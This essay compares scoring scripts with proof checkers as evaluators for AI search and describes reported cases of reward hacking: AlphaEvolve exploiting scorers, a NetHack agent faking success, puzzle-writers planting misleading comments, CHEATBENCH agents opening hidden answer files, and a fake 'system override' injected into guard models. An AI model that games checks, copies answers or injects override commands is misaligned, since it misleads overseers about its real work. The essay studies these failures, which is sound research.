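Careful arithmetic doesn't help if the script measures the wrong quantity. In geometry, mathematicians remove a singularity, such as a sharp point on a surface, through a series of steps called blow-ups. They want a measure of the singularity's severity that improves with every step. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes early AlphaEvolve runs that used a count related to the number of steps taken so far. Such a count always changes in the right direction, whatever happens to the singularity.

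The same can happen when a script tests only some cases. Georgiev and colleagues instructed AlphaEvolve to find a way to tile square grids of any size, but they scored it only on grids whose side is a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids, while its results for other sizes were inconsistent.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of AI systems finding unexpected solutions. In one, researchers trained an agent to reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. The agent achieved an unprecedented 40% success rate without ever leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters on the screen change appearance at random. Eventually a nearby monster looked like the Oracle, and the game's programmed check counted this as success.

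Earlier agents had faced the same check without finding the loophole. The researchers suspected that their agent found it because it explored the game more effectively. A programmed checker can therefore seem reliable for years and then fail under a stronger search.

More ability can also make an agent less likely to exploit a loophole. Dharna and colleagues describe a Minecraft agent that earned a reward for making items. It learned to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it, and the reward script counted the item although the agent couldn't use it. A version trained first on the opening minutes of human games avoided this because it could already craft real tools, which led to larger rewards later. In the overlap problem, by contrast, no legitimate function could come close to the false one's score.

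### What a proof checker guarantees

A proof checker such as Lean takes a statement and a proposed proof in a formal language, and accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed logical rules. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) distinguishes searching with a scoring script, where the goal is to find the object with the highest value, from searching with a proof checker, where the goal is to find a certificate that a claim is true. It adds that both work only in fields where someone can write an evaluator. Nobody can write a proof checker for whether an essay is persuasive, for example.

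A proof checker with correct code never accepts an invalid proof, however strange the proof or long the search. A scoring script usually lacks this guarantee because it tests only a sample of cases, and a search can find answers that pass those cases but fail others.

Even a low error rate matters on hard problems. Suppose a test suite passes one wrong program in 1,000. If a language model writes a correct program 1% of the time, 9% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it writes a correct one only once in 10,000 attempts, that share rises to 91%. With a sound proof checker, it is zero in both cases.

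Drawing more independent programs makes it more likely that some program will pass, but doesn't change these percentages. Stopping at the first pass is therefore safer than picking the program that a reward model scores highest, because a larger sample favours larger errors in the reward model's scores. But if a wrong program does more harm than no program, extra attempts at a very hard problem can still make things worse. A system like AlphaEvolve, which builds on whatever scored well before, can also move towards false passes.

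Georgiev and colleagues used a scoring script and then a proof checker. AlphaEvolve searched for small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, and a script scored its programs on many prime numbers p. For one construction in three dimensions, a second AI system, Deep Think, derived a proof that the set has at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. For p = 5, this bound is 53 of the 125 points in the space. A third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof in Lean, the proof checker. The script could only show that the construction worked for the primes it tested, but the proof covered infinitely many. In four dimensions the argument was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

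A proof checker doesn't test whether the formal statement expresses what its author meant. Fermat's Last Theorem implies that no positive whole numbers satisfy x³ + y³ = z³. If someone asks a system for a counterexample but leaves out "positive", the system can answer x = 0, y = 1 and z = 1, and the checker will correctly accept it. A search is likely to find such an answer early, because the mistaken question is much easier than the intended one.

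This weak point is smaller than the one in a scoring script. People have to check the statement and the definitions it uses, which may be a few lines long, but not the proof, which may be thousands. They still need to know the subject. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes a similar point about AlphaEvolve, where the mathematician's job includes designing scores that reflect the intended mathematics.

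### Going around the checker

An agent with access to files and tools can also get a good result without fooling the checker, by finding someone else's answer. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens. Each task called for honest work but contained a clue to a shortcut. In one, the agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata pointed to a file with the coordinates. The agent was counted as cheating if it tried to open the file, but not if it only noticed the clue.

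Across ten task categories, the average cheating rate ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. In the mathematics category, where agents could open an archive with a claimed proof of the conjecture they were supposed to prove themselves, the nine agents cheated between 52% and 98% of the time. A proof checker wouldn't stop this, because it accepts any valid proof, including a copied one. Passing the checker guarantees that the theorem is true, which may be all a mathematician needs, but not that the agent can prove theorems.

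On a matched set of tasks, two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer of the planted clues than newer agents did, and cheated less often when they found one. Better exploration therefore explains only part of the newer agents' higher cheating rates. Phan and colleagues didn't vary how long an agent could search, so their results don't show whether the same agent cheats more when it can search longer.

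### Both kinds of checker in one system

A few of the systems that Dharna and colleagues describe used both a learned and a programmed check. In one, a language model wrote programming puzzles with solutions, to build a collection that covered every combination of skills. A programmed check verified that the code was correct, and a second language model labelled the skills each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed its simple puzzles needed advanced skills, and the second model copied these claims into its labels. The learned check failed on code that had passed the programmed one. The researchers fixed the problem by hiding the comments from the labelling model.

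In NetHack, by contrast, the loophole was in the game's programmed check for the Oracle, which the agent's training combined with a learned reward for apparent progress.

A third project used learned checkers throughout. It searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers, and scored each prompt by the probability a safety classifier assigned to the answer being unsafe. The search found prompts so unusual that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and the collection filled up with useless prompts. A learned judge that compared two answers at a time was harder to exploit. Results can therefore depend on how developers use a learned checker, as well as on whether they use one.

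Georgiev and colleagues also let AlphaEvolve write programs that questioned other language models. In a logic puzzle, three cheap models played guards who lie or tell the truth according to set rules, and a script counted the prize money. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 of a possible $110 on average because the questions confused the guards. It then tried simpler wording, and finally a fake "system override" that ordered the guards to tell the truth, which earned the full $110. The script counted the money correctly but had no rule against manipulating the guards, so the search exploited both the missing rule and the models' tendency to obey the fake override.

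These cases don't establish which kind of error a search finds sooner. A reward model's small errors affect even a choice between two answers, and the harm often grows gradually as the sample gets larger. A loophole in a script has no effect until the search finds it, and can then completely determine which answer the search picks. Tests with small budgets are therefore more likely to reveal a reward model's ordinary errors than a script's loophole. But a reward model can also have rare, enormous errors, and a badly written script can be easy to fool from the start.

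None of these studies had both kinds of checker choose from the same answers at several search budgets. Programming problems would suit such a test. A system could generate up to 10,000 programs for each problem and choose once with a reward model and once with a short test suite. A much larger set of hidden tests and human review would show which checker's choices got worse as the number of programs grew.
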